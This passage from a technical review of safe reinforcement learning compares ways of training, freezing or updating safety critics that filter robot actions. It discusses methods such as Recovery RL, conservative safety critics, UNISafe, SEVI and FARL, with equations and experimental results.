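| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

The second policy increased the share of violations in the data about tenfold in most tasks. In the four tasks where the researchers checked the critic against outcomes, its errors also clustered much more tightly around zero. This is good evidence that the critic benefits from more violations. But the paradox doesn't always prevent safe behaviour, since the agent in HalfCheetah reached zero cost without help. In PointPush, the difference in cost was smaller than the variation between runs.

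The source of the violations also mattered. When Yang and colleagues doubled the KL limit, the average cost across eight tasks, relative to a standard unconstrained algorithm, rose from 0.003 to 0.060. In CarPush, it rose from 0.016 to 0.387, and the agent earned almost no reward. Using the second policy much more often also raised the average cost, and they suspect distribution shift was the cause. Violations are most useful when they resemble mistakes the main policy might make. Recovery RL's data, which came from steering straight at obstacles, was far from ideal by this standard.

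This approach requires a setting where failures do no harm. Yang and colleagues intend the method for simulators, where only the final policy has to be safe. For robots that learn in the real world, they suggest combining it with methods that allow violations only inside a model of the environment. The critic's accuracy would then depend on how well the model predicts failures that the real robot has rarely or never experienced.

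### Learning from failures and remembering them

Without a simulator, a critic that keeps learning needs real failures to correct many of its false-safe errors. These failures can also make it reject actions that are safe enough to allow. For example, the critic might be a table whose entries move a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, with a risk threshold of 0.1. If an approved action with any positive risk estimate leads to an immediate failure, its entry rises above 0.1, and the agent stops taking it. This happens after two attempts on average for an action with a true risk of 0.5, but it also happens after 50 attempts on average for an action with a true risk of 0.02, which the agent should allow.

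Smaller updates or repeated training on old successes would make the agent less likely to give up a useful action the way the beginner driver in the earlier example gave up narrow roads.

Continued training can also make the critic worse at detecting rare dangers. In Recovery RL's block task, a uniformly drawn batch of 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 violations at the start, but fewer than four after 80,000 more steps without a violation. The buffer for this task holds at most 100,000 transitions, so if the oldest data is removed first, the offline violations would soon start to disappear.

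Engineers can avoid this by keeping the offline data separate and including some of it in every batch. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes RLPD, a method that draws each batch from both fixed offline data and new experience. If half of each batch came from the block task's offline data, every batch would contain about nine of the original violations.

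*FORCE* (2026) uses a related idea before full online learning begins. The current policy collects a small batch of experience, which is added to the offline data so that the critic can learn about the states the policy visits. An agent training a safety critic this way would still need some protection while it collected the batch.

However, keeping too much old data also has drawbacks. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between retaining offline knowledge and adapting to new conditions, and notes that performance can drop when an agent first goes online. Some agents end up worse than agents trained from scratch, according to *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026). It proposes preserving the pretrained structure at first and gradually removing the offline constraint. Cai, Zhang and Wang, in *Provably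 Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, also reduce the influence of offline data over time, while a separate guardian ensures that the agent's actions follow the safety rules.

Some researchers replace the pretrained critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining* reports that this gives more accurate value estimates during online learning than the usual approach of continuing with the pretrained critic. It also describes a compromise called OPT, which trains a new critic on offline data and a small amount of online data, then combines its estimates with the old critic's on a schedule. Chen and colleagues, however, got better results from correcting their pretrained critics than from training new ones on the same data. An agent that filters its actions from the first step also needs the pretrained critic at least until a new one has learned.

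Most of this work on mixing old and new data concerns reward critics, for which forgetting is less harmful. As the agent improves, its new data contains more reward, so old data becomes less important. A safety critic's new data, however, contains fewer failures over time. Unless the dynamics have changed, engineers therefore have good reason to keep the old failures in the training data, even after the task policy has become much safer than the policy that caused them.

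## The view that the agent should be kept where the critic has data

Even if engineers keep updating a critic, they discover many of its false-safe errors only when the agent fails. Some researchers therefore try to keep the agent away from states and actions that the critic's data doesn't cover. A neural network doesn't store how often each action was tried in each state, so designers need another way to recognise unfamiliar actions, or must limit how far the task policy can move from the behaviour in the data.

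The case for this view depends on how much harm failures do. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the robot, repairs take two hours, and refusing the action wastes one minute. Taking the action loses six minutes on average, so refusing is better. If a failure loses only ten minutes, the average loss is half a minute, and refusing is worse. In practice nobody knows the chance of failure for an unfamiliar action, which strengthens the case for caution when failures are severe.

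### Raising the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, developed an early version of this approach. They took a method for learning from fixed datasets, which deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions, and reversed its sign so that the critic overestimates their risk. The critic's loss becomes

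L = ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + w · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)])

The squared term is the usual safety Bellman error. The added term, weighted by w, is the critic's average estimate for the recorded actions minus its average estimate for the actions the current task policy would choose in the same states. Training reduces the loss by lowering the estimates for the recorded actions and raising those for the policy's actions. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, the two changes cancel out.

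In a lookup table, the loss is lowest when

Q(s, a) = target + w · (π/μ − 1)

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action in that state and μ is the action's share of the data for that state. Suppose w is 0.05 and an action makes up 10 per cent of the data. If the policy chooses it 40 per cent of the time, its estimated risk rises by 0.15. If the policy chooses it only 2 per cent of the time, the estimate falls by 0.04. For an action that is missing from the data, nothing holds the estimate down, so it rises to 1, where Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap it.

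The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's actions, but it may underestimate the risk of an action that the policy seldom takes. The formula only roughly approximates what a network learns. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a weight of 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with weights of 0.05 and 5.

A larger gap is that the added term covers only recorded states. It raises the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions in those states but does not directly change the estimates in states missing from the data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much each update can change the task policy, to keep the agent from reaching too many unrecorded states at once.

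### How a limit on the policy limits its visits

A small change in a policy can greatly change which states it visits. One can measure this change by weighting the visit at step k by (1 − γ)γ^k, so that the weights over a whole run add up to 1. Suppose the old and new policies start from the same state and face the same chance events. In each state, one can pair their random choices so that the chosen actions differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance between the policies' action probabilities.

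Until the policies choose differently, they visit the same states. If they first differ at step k, only the visits after step k can change, and those have a combined weight of γ^(k+1). This is γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of step k itself. Adding up over all steps gives

shift in visits ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × average distance between the policies

where the average is over the states that the old policy visits. The bound given earlier for the largest distance in any state follows from this one.

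If the average distance is 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the shift is at most 0.09. A critic's error is never more than 1, so its average error can rise by at most 0.10 once the changed actions are included. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the shift rises to 0.99, which is almost no guarantee, since two distributions with nothing in common have a distance of 1. The bound is somewhat loose because it keeps counting disagreements after the two runs have separated. If the distance is at most 0.01 in every state, counting only the first disagreement lowers the bound to about 0.50, which means that changing one action in a hundred could still move half of the weight to new states.

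The figure for γ = 0.9 is reassuring partly because it gives little weight to most of a long run. The first 22 steps carry about 90 per cent of the weight, so a robot that walks for 500 steps could end up somewhere quite new without changing the measured shift much.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the average KL divergence between the old and new policies to 0.01 per update. By Pinsker's inequality, this allows an average total variation distance of up to 0.07. They set γ to 0.99, so the bound on the shift is 7, which is larger than any possible shift.

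Small shifts can also add up, because the limit applies to each update, not the total. Fifteen updates of 0.07 in the same direction can produce a policy that never acts like the original. Such a limit can't protect a frozen critic for long. It is more useful when the critic is still learning, as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, because the critic can train on data from each new policy before the policy moves further. Designers could instead limit the total distance from the policy that collected the pretraining data, but the agent could then never learn a task that requires very different behaviour.

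### A bound on failures and its assumptions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues combine the pessimistic critic and the update limit in a theorem. With high probability, the failure rate of the updated policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure rate that the designers allow, and ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of samples. The critic's average overestimate, Δ, lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the change in which states the agent visits, and contains δ, the KL limit, and ε_C, the largest difference in any state between the average risk of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's.

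With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. To keep it below an allowed failure rate of 0.03, ε_C would have to be below about 0.00002. Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its largest possible value, which is 2. The critic would then have to overestimate risk by more than 28 to guarantee the allowed failure rate, but its estimates are capped at 1, so it can't overestimate by more than 1. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't guarantee safety at the settings they used.

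It also leaves out an important source of error, the mistakes a neural network makes early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge they can't account for precisely.

The agent is supposed to keep drawing actions until one passes the critic's check, so an extremely pessimistic critic that rates every action as dangerous would keep it from ever moving. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore have the agent stop after 100 draws and take the action the critic rates least dangerous, even if its estimate is above the threshold. This keeps the robot moving, but it breaks the theorem's assumptions early in training.

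The experiments support using the method more strongly than the theorem does. They covered five simulated environments, with tasks that included driving a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling the block, and making a four-legged robot walk. The method reduced the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. One earlier method, which used 20 critics and treated their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, also came close to zero failures eventually, but much later than the conservative critic did.

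Lower values of χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set χ to zero, the agents still failed quite often at first. The researchers ran each method only four times, and the critic kept learning throughout, so the results don't show how well pessimism alone would protect an agent with a frozen critic.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss makes the critic pessimistic but does not separately measure how unfamiliar an action is. UNISafe, introduced in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), adds such a measure to the latent safety filter described earlier, which learns its safety values from futures simulated in a world model.

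In a simulated driving example from Seo and colleagues, the world model had never been trained on the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the original filter would have rated the drive as safe. Checking whether the predicted state looked familiar would not have helped, because the model had replaced an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one. UNISafe therefore measures the uncertainty of the transition, meaning the current latent state together with the proposed action.

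To do this, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random parameters and learn the same prediction task. Each network predicts the next latent state as a range with a centre and a spread. Their disagreement is

u = spread of the combined prediction − average spread of the individual predictions

with spread measured by a form of entropy. If every network predicts the same wide range, the outcome is random but the networks agree, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large. This separates a lack of knowledge from randomness that more data would not remove.

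The designers then need a threshold for u. To set it, Seo and colleagues hold out some trajectories from the same source as the training data and use conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating error rates. Suppose they hold out 99 trajectories and want at least 95 per cent of familiar trajectories to have at least 90 per cent of their transitions pass. For each held-out trajectory, they find the value of u that 90 per cent of its transitions stay below. The threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 values. The guarantee holds for new trajectories from the same source.

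But this limits only false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar transition will exceed the threshold. False alarms can also still be common, since a familiar trajectory of 300 steps could contain 30 and meet the 90 per cent standard.

UNISafe uses the result to change the original filter's safety margin ℓ, which is negative in a failure state. The new margin is

ℓ′ = min{ ℓ, κ · (ε − u) }

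where ε is the threshold and κ is a positive constant. If κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the new margin is −0.3, so the filter counts the transition as a failure even if ℓ is 5. Seo and colleagues then compute the safety value from ℓ′ as before. A state becomes unsafe if the agent can no longer avoid unfamiliar transitions, and the backup policy learns to steer away from them as well as from known failures. A simple alarm would have sounded only once the agent was about to leave familiar territory.

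### Where the uncertainty-aware filter helped

In one test, the simulated car had to stay out of an area that none of its 1,000 training trajectories entered. The filter correctly classified 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones, but these rates depended heavily on the threshold. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43 per cent of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3 instead, the filter recognised 96 per cent of unsafe states but only 85 per cent of safe ones.

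In a harder task, Block Plucking, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter on the task policy | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative loss, no uncertainty measure | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
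| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original latent filter but replaced about five times as many actions. The last version, which also counted randomness as uncertainty, had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but far more of its runs ended without a result. The conservative loss, which is from the same family as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' added term, did worse than the latent filter, so identifying unfamiliar transitions explicitly helped in this task.

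Examples of failure were still useful in training. A filter trained only on successful runs, for which every failure was unfamiliar, had a failure rate of 28 per cent.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it down. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 collapses and 150 runs of random movement without contact. When the researchers replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the original filter did.

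These tests show that using uncertainty can improve a filter trained on limited data, but they don't fully test what happens when the task policy changes. In Block Plucking, all 3,000 training trajectories came from the same task policy that the filter later restricted. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state, and they note that a world model can be wrong about familiar transitions too.

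### Uncertainty from one network

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, return to a critic that estimates the probability of failure directly. Their evidential critic produces a risk estimate and an uncertainty estimate each time it runs, so it doesn't need an ensemble.

The critic first converts risks from the range between 0 and 1 to a logit scale, which covers all numbers. For each state and action, it outputs a central estimate on this scale and three further numbers. Two of these give v, the expected random variation in the training target. The other, ν, represents the amount of evidence. The uncertainty is

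uncertainty = v/ν

much as the uncertainty of an average falls when researchers take more measurements. If v is 2, the uncertainty is 1 with ν = 2 and 0.2 with ν = 10. During training, an extra penalty discourages the network from giving a high ν when its estimate is far from the target.

That penalty applies only to recorded transitions, so the loss does not directly force ν down for actions missing from the data. The network has to generalise from places where it has little evidence. Shithil and Liu checked this by training critics on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 trajectories from one type of failure. The uncertainty on held-out trajectories fell as the training data increased, as they wanted.

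A recovery policy overrides the task policy's action when either the estimated risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. In Block Plucking, for example, the thresholds are 0.44 for risk and 0.56 for uncertainty. Shithil and Liu choose them before task learning, using 50 successful runs and 50 failures. The recovery policy learns from human demonstrations that start close to a failure and return to safety.

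Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with a SQRL-style critic, which has no uncertainty estimate. They also compared it with two other ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble, and dropout, which runs the same network several times with random parts switched off. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe trajectories and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so random guessing scores 0.5.

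| Task under altered conditions | SQRL-style | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI | Unsafe trajectories that SEVI detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Plucking | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 73% |
| Transport Nut | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 48% |
| USB Insertion | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 57% |

SEVI had the best score in every task, but it missed over 40% of the unsafe trajectories in USB Insertion and over half in Transport Nut. When Shithil and Liu removed the uncertainty estimate, SEVI's scores fell to 0.66, 0.46 and 0.59, about the same as the SQRL-style critic's. The improvement therefore came from the uncertainty estimate, not from better risk estimates.

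SEVI was also faster than the ensemble on the real robot, taking 2.6 milliseconds per check compared with 8.2. The robot chose an action every 100 milliseconds, so either method would have been fast enough. The difference would matter more for a robot with larger networks or less time between actions.

### SEVI on a learning robot

These tests changed the images and the layout of the task, for example by adding objects or changing the cable's position. They don't show how well the critic works with a new task policy. The tests of online learning are more relevant, because the task policy changed throughout.

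In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a motherboard slot without pressing too hard or touching certain areas. Shithil and Liu gave each method three training sessions of three hours each. They counted unsafe events during training and tested the final policy from each session 50 times.

| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
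| No filter | 71% | 56 |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery policy | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, intervening on risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, intervening on risk or uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

All three filters used the same recovery policy, so full SEVI's better result can't be due to better recovery behaviour. The result also held with two different styles of recovery. The pattern was the same in both simulated tasks, although full SEVI's advantage over the SQRL-style critic was smaller there, with 30 per cent fewer unsafe events in Block Plucking and 13 per cent fewer in Transport Nut.

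Across the three tasks, the rule combining risk and uncertainty led to 31 per cent fewer unsafe events than intervening on uncertainty alone, and 24 per cent fewer than intervening on risk alone. Uncertainty was not a good guide on its own because unfamiliar actions are sometimes harmless and familiar ones can be known to be dangerous.

This is strong evidence that an uncertainty check can help while a policy learns, at least for tasks where engineers can record failures and recoveries beforehand. However, the hardware results come from only three sessions per method, and each task began with 50 successful demonstrations that kept much of the behaviour familiar.

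### When the dynamics change but the inputs look familiar

An uncertainty estimate based on the current state and proposed action can show only that this pair is unfamiliar. If a floor becomes slippery but looks the same, the pair is as familiar as before, so the critic's uncertainty stays low even though the action now has a different effect.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in one zone as it had in training. UNISafe's networks still agreed with each other in that zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong". The adaptive method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* also failed. It checks for a gap between the critic's estimate and its bootstrapped target, but both came from the same mistaken world model and were consistent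 with each other.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state the world model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image. The recent errors determine the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. When the car entered the fast zone, the errors rose, the region grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. The method can react only after some wrong predictions, so it is of little use if the first mistake is fatal.

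In a hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed actions from failed throws and counted how many each filter rescued. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, an action unlike those in its training data. It did much worse when the camera images were outdated, because they still looked normal. With outdated images, the best existing filter rescued only half as many throws as the new method.

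The fast zone changes the dynamics, and the delayed images change the observations. Only the sudden jerk resembles what happens when a task policy learns new behaviour. The results therefore suggest that ensemble disagreement is better at detecting unfamiliar actions than changes in the environment, though the evidence is weak because it covers only one kind of unfamiliar action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* also mainly tests changes in conditions. Its critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next half second. The robot trained on flat ground and then faced pushes, uneven terrain and random noise in its actions. The noise was meant to imitate a worse policy, but the policy did not change. The robot succeeded more often when this critic filtered its actions than with no filter or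 with one that predicted only one step ahead.

This method uses uncertainty in two opposing ways. It trains several critics and relies on the most pessimistic predictions, which makes intervention more likely. But when the critics disagree, it also lets the corrected action fall further short of the safety requirement. If they disagree enough, the filter makes at most half the correction it would otherwise make. The rationale is that a network may be an unreliable guide to how to change an action in an unfamiliar state. A strict version of the view in this section would require larger corrections when the critics disagree.

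### The cost of pessimism

If the critic wrongly judges a safe action unsafe, the error can persist, because refusing the action produces no data about it. Pessimism makes such errors harder to correct, since it treats a lack of data as a reason to refuse. For example, if the critic is uncertain about a safe shortcut, the filter refuses it, and the uncertainty never falls.

The filter can relax if the critic keeps learning and the robot is allowed to take actions just inside the limit, because each one provides evidence about similar actions slightly further out. If the critic and its measure of uncertainty are frozen, the limit stays where pretraining left it. Seo and colleagues suggest using uncertainty as a reward for exploration, so that an agent would seek out unfamiliar transitions where it is safe to do so. The agent would then seek high values of the same uncertainty measure during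 data collection and avoid them during the task.

Interventions can become less frequent because the task policy has changed, even if the filter is as cautious as before. In Shithil and Liu's USB task, SEVI intervened less often as training went on. The policy may have learned good behaviour, but it could also have given up useful actions that the filter kept refusing. SEVI's higher success rate makes it unlikely that losing useful actions was a large problem there.

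In other tests, caution did prevent robots from finishing their tasks. Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the camera images or changed the time between the world model's steps, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of any filter, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar, and the arm often stalled. Predicting further ahead can have a similar effect. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* extended the prediction from half a second to a full second, the filter became too restrictive under altered conditions and sometimes reduced the success rate as well as the reward.

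Stopping early is often better than failing, since a person can restart a stalled robot arm more easily than repair a broken one. But some robots have no safe way to stop, such as a drone that has to stay in the air while it waits for a familiar option.

SEVI's recovery policy for the USB task learned from 200 demonstrations, all starting near known kinds of failure, so like the critic, it may have no relevant data when an unfamiliar state triggers the handover. Shithil and Liu train it to stay close to the demonstrated actions, which reduces the risk of strange behaviour but doesn't make those actions suitable for a new state. SEVI also checks only the task policy's action, so the recovery policy's action runs even if the critic's uncertainty about it would be just as high.

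UNISafe is better protected in principle, because its backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions. But in the task with the globe and vase, Cao and Bansal found that it often drove the arm into unfamiliar states from which it could not recover. They identify a related weakness in their own method, whose statistical guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. This can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions.

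Returning control to the task policy can be just as difficult. Cao and Bansal's policy had learned from uninterrupted demonstrations, so it sometimes failed to resume the task after the filter moved the arm away. Engineers can reduce both problems by recording recoveries from many more states and by training the task policy with the filter on. They could also have the critic check the recovery action before it runs. But if the task policy's action and the recovery action are both unfamiliar, a rule that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous provides no basis for choosing between them.

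## What experiments show about freezing or updating the critic

Supporters of reusing a pretrained safety critic and supporters of continuing to train it disagree most about how much safety an agent loses if its critic is frozen after pretraining.

### Switching off the updates in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of Recovery RL one at a time in their block task. Skipping pretraining did much more harm than turning off updates to the critic and the recovery policy.

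Recovery RL still performed well when its offline dataset was cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and its performance dropped significantly only below 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 transitions would contain only about 18 violations, so a critic can apparently learn something useful from very few failures.

These results favour reuse, since most of the benefit seems to come from what the critic learns before the task starts. But the experiment with smaller datasets varied only the offline data, and Recovery RL normally keeps updating the critic during the task. New experience may have made up for the missing data, so a frozen critic might need more than 1,000 transitions.

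### Why the block task was an easy case

The offline safety data closely matched the task because the controller that collected it guided the gripper towards the same red block that the task policy had to reach. This controller also produced 1,000 transitions of successful lifts for pretraining the task policy's reward critic. The task policy therefore probably visited many of the states in the safety data from the start, which left little coverage mismatch for updates to the safety critic to correct.

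Target mismatch was probably small too, because the critic, like SQRL's, had a horizon of only a few steps, so it matters less if its estimates are based on an outdated policy. With the model-based version's discount factor of 0.85 and threshold of 0.35, a critic with exact estimates flags an inevitable failure only if it is at most six steps away. The limit is four steps in the model-free version.

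Thananjeyan and colleagues also froze the critic and the recovery policy together, so freezing either one could have caused the small drop in performance. The recovery policy was already acting in nearly all of the full system's violations in this task, so a critic that was better at detecting danger could have prevented few of them unless it had activated the recovery policy earlier or led to better recovery actions through training.

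The ablations covered only the block task. The surgical robot would have been a more revealing test because the critic's accuracy was clearly the main problem there.

### Giving the policy a safety estimate as an input

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, compared frozen and updated versions of a different kind of safety model after moving it to a new task. The model estimates how many steps the agent will take to reach an unsafe state, giving a probability for each possibility, such as 0.6 for one step, 0.3 for two steps and 0.1 for anything longer. To train it, they label every state in each finished episode with the number of actions the agent took from there before it reached an unsafe state. If the episode contained no unsafe state, the label is the longest time the model considers.

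Mani and colleagues add such an estimate to the task policy's observations, and the policy learns from experience how to use it. A safety critic would instead use the estimate to reject actions.

Errors in a frozen model do less harm when the policy receives the model's danger estimate as an input than when a filter acts on it. Suppose that, in a new task, the model predicts danger in three steps when it is really six steps away. A filter that intervenes at three steps would always intervene too early, but a policy can learn that a prediction of three is still fairly safe. The estimate only has to be consistently related to the actual danger. If it is useless, the policy still has its original observations.

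A safety estimate given to the policy as an input offers no protection until the policy has learned to use it, and even then the policy can choose a dangerous action. A frozen critic whose estimates work well as an input might therefore work badly as a filter.

The model first learned in PointButton1, where a simulated robot must press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards and moving objects. It then moved to PointGoal1, where the robot must reach a target position without entering unsafe areas. The task policy learned with Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that tries to keep average cost below a limit.

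| What the agent brought to the new task | Frozen safety model | Fine-tuned safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety model only | Learned faster than an agent with no safety model, but ended with lower performance than one whose safety model learned from scratch | Ended about level with the agent whose safety model learned from scratch, and met the cost limit sooner |
| Safety model and policy | Learned faster than an agent that brought only the policy | Learned faster still and kept to the cost limit better |

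Mani and colleagues attribute the frozen model's lower final performance to the different distributions of unsafe states in the two tasks. For instance, pressing the wrong button is a violation in PointButton1 but irrelevant in PointGoal1. The frozen model helped at first but later limited performance, which suggests that a short test would make freezing look better than a long one would.

The evidence comes from one pair of tasks with the same robot. The model may also help performance more than safety. When it learned alongside the policy in PointGoal1, without transfer, the average return rose from 6.25 to 11.63, but the cost fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps.

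Mani and colleagues also compared a model trained on data from many past policies with one trained only on the current policy's runs. The current policy's data gives a more accurate target, but the broader data led to better results. They attribute this partly to broader coverage and partly to the model changing less whenever the policy changes. A filter might benefit less from the broader data, because it has no way to learn that the model's estimates are consistently too high or too low. (Even Mani and colleagues discard data from much older policies when they use algorithms such as Constrained Policy Optimization.)

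### A pretrained critic that fell behind a new one

Fine-tuning may not fully correct a pretrained critic. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* with a task critic, which estimates future reward instead of risk. They controlled a simulated robot arm with a large, frozen pretrained policy that follows written instructions. At each decision, the policy proposed 32 actions, and the robot executed the one the critic rated highest.

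Researchers pretrained a critic on 64 tasks in which a robot had to pick up eight kinds of object, each in eight scenes. They then compared it with an untrained critic in two tests, one with unfamiliar scenes and one with unfamiliar objects. Both critics learned from new data in repeated rounds. The pretrained critic started with a much higher success rate, but it lost its lead within one round and then fell behind the other critic in both tests.

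One possible reason is loss of plasticity, where a network becomes worse at learning from new data after long training on old data. Korniak and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* describes WSRL, a method that may help with task critics by recalibrating the pretrained critic on only new data during a warm-up stage.

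Both critics kept learning, so this experiment compares two starting points and does not directly test freezing. The early lead would also matter much more for a safety critic, because an untrained one would provide no useful protection during the first round, and a round normally contained 20 episodes per task.

In other experiments, Korniak and colleagues found some support for reusing critics. They trained critics on one set of objects and used them to choose actions for other objects without further training. When the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, the success rate rose from 29 to 42 per cent for atomisers and from 24 to 44 per cent for wine bottles. The larger set included soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects, so the critic probably benefited from similar examples. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that often require completely different movements, the critics did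 not improve results on unfamiliar tasks.

A safety critic may transfer less well than these results suggest. To choose the best of 32 actions, a critic only has to rank them correctly, so overrating all of them by 0.2 doesn't change its choice. But a safety critic compares each estimate with a fixed threshold. If it underestimates every risk by 0.2, a threshold of 0.1 will allow actions with a true risk of up to 0.3.

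### A frozen safety model on real robots

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen safety model to protect a real robot arm while it learned. The method, FARL, pretrains a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model on demonstrations, then updates only the task policy during online learning.

When the task policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next few steps and the chance of failure at each, assuming the task policy stays in control. FARL adds up these probabilities, giving less weight to later steps. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

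FARL freezes its world model but always simulates steps with the latest task policy. If the policy learns to push objects harder, the next check will simulate harder pushes. A frozen network that outputs a risk estimate directly would still base its estimate on the old, gentler pushes. FARL can therefore avoid estimating risk for an outdated policy without further training of its safety model.

The target still tends to overestimate risk because the simulation ignores the recovery policy's later interventions. If the training data contains no hard pushes, the world model may also predict their effects badly.

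Li and colleagues reduced the coverage problem by collecting failures that the robot was likely to encounter. In simulation, they added noise to the pretrained task policy and recorded the runs that failed. For the real robot, a person steered the arm into likely failures by remote control. Collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

In four simulated tasks, FARL had on average 43.6 per cent fewer episodes with failures than the same learning method without a safety filter. Li and colleagues also tested versions of FARL with one part replaced. In one version, a critic like Recovery RL's replaced the world model for estimating risk. In another, the agent kept the world model but planned its recovery actions instead of using the recovery policy. The table gives the average number of episodes with failures during a million steps of training.

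| Simulated task | FARL | Recovery RL's type of critic | Planned recovery actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hitting a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model led to fewer failures than the simpler critic in every task, though in the vase task the difference was smaller than the variation between FARL's runs. Li and colleagues do not say whether the simpler critic kept learning online, so this is not a clean comparison of frozen and updated critics.

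On the real robot, FARL reduced failures by an average of 73.1 per cent across three tasks. The arm had to push a fragile object to a place behind a wall, push an object while avoiding a flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball on uneven turf. Li and colleagues counted failed state-action pairs over 50 training episodes per task, so an arm that stayed in a failed state for several steps may have counted as more than one failure. The final reward was almost the same in the wall task and higher with FARL in the other two.

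A frozen safety model can be useful during a short period of learning. Li and colleagues did not test an updated one, so it is unknown whether that would have been better. They kept the recovery policy frozen because online learning produced too few failures to train it on. They report that freezing it made exploration safer, but give no figures. Their task policies also started from demonstrations and had only 50 episodes in which to move into unfamiliar states.

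### What changes when engineers update a critic

Updating a critic can change its target, its coverage and what it has learned about the dynamics, all at once. If the recovery policy learns from the critic, that policy changes too. Each experimental result therefore has several possible explanations.

| Comparison | Differences that could explain the result |
|---|---|
| Recovery RL with and without updates | Target, coverage and recovery skill |
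| Frozen and fine-tuned safety models in PointGoal1 | Target, coverage and knowledge of the new task's hazards |
| Pretrained and new task critics | Starting parameters and the data that each critic's choices produced |
| FARL's world model and Recovery RL's type of critic | Network design, how far ahead the model looks, and possibly the target and whether the critic kept learning |

Counting failures does not distinguish between these explanations. In FARL's ball task, switching to planned recovery actions more than doubled the number of episodes with failures, even though the risk estimates came from the same world model. An updated system could likewise have fewer accidents because its recovery policy improved, even if its critic is no more accurate.

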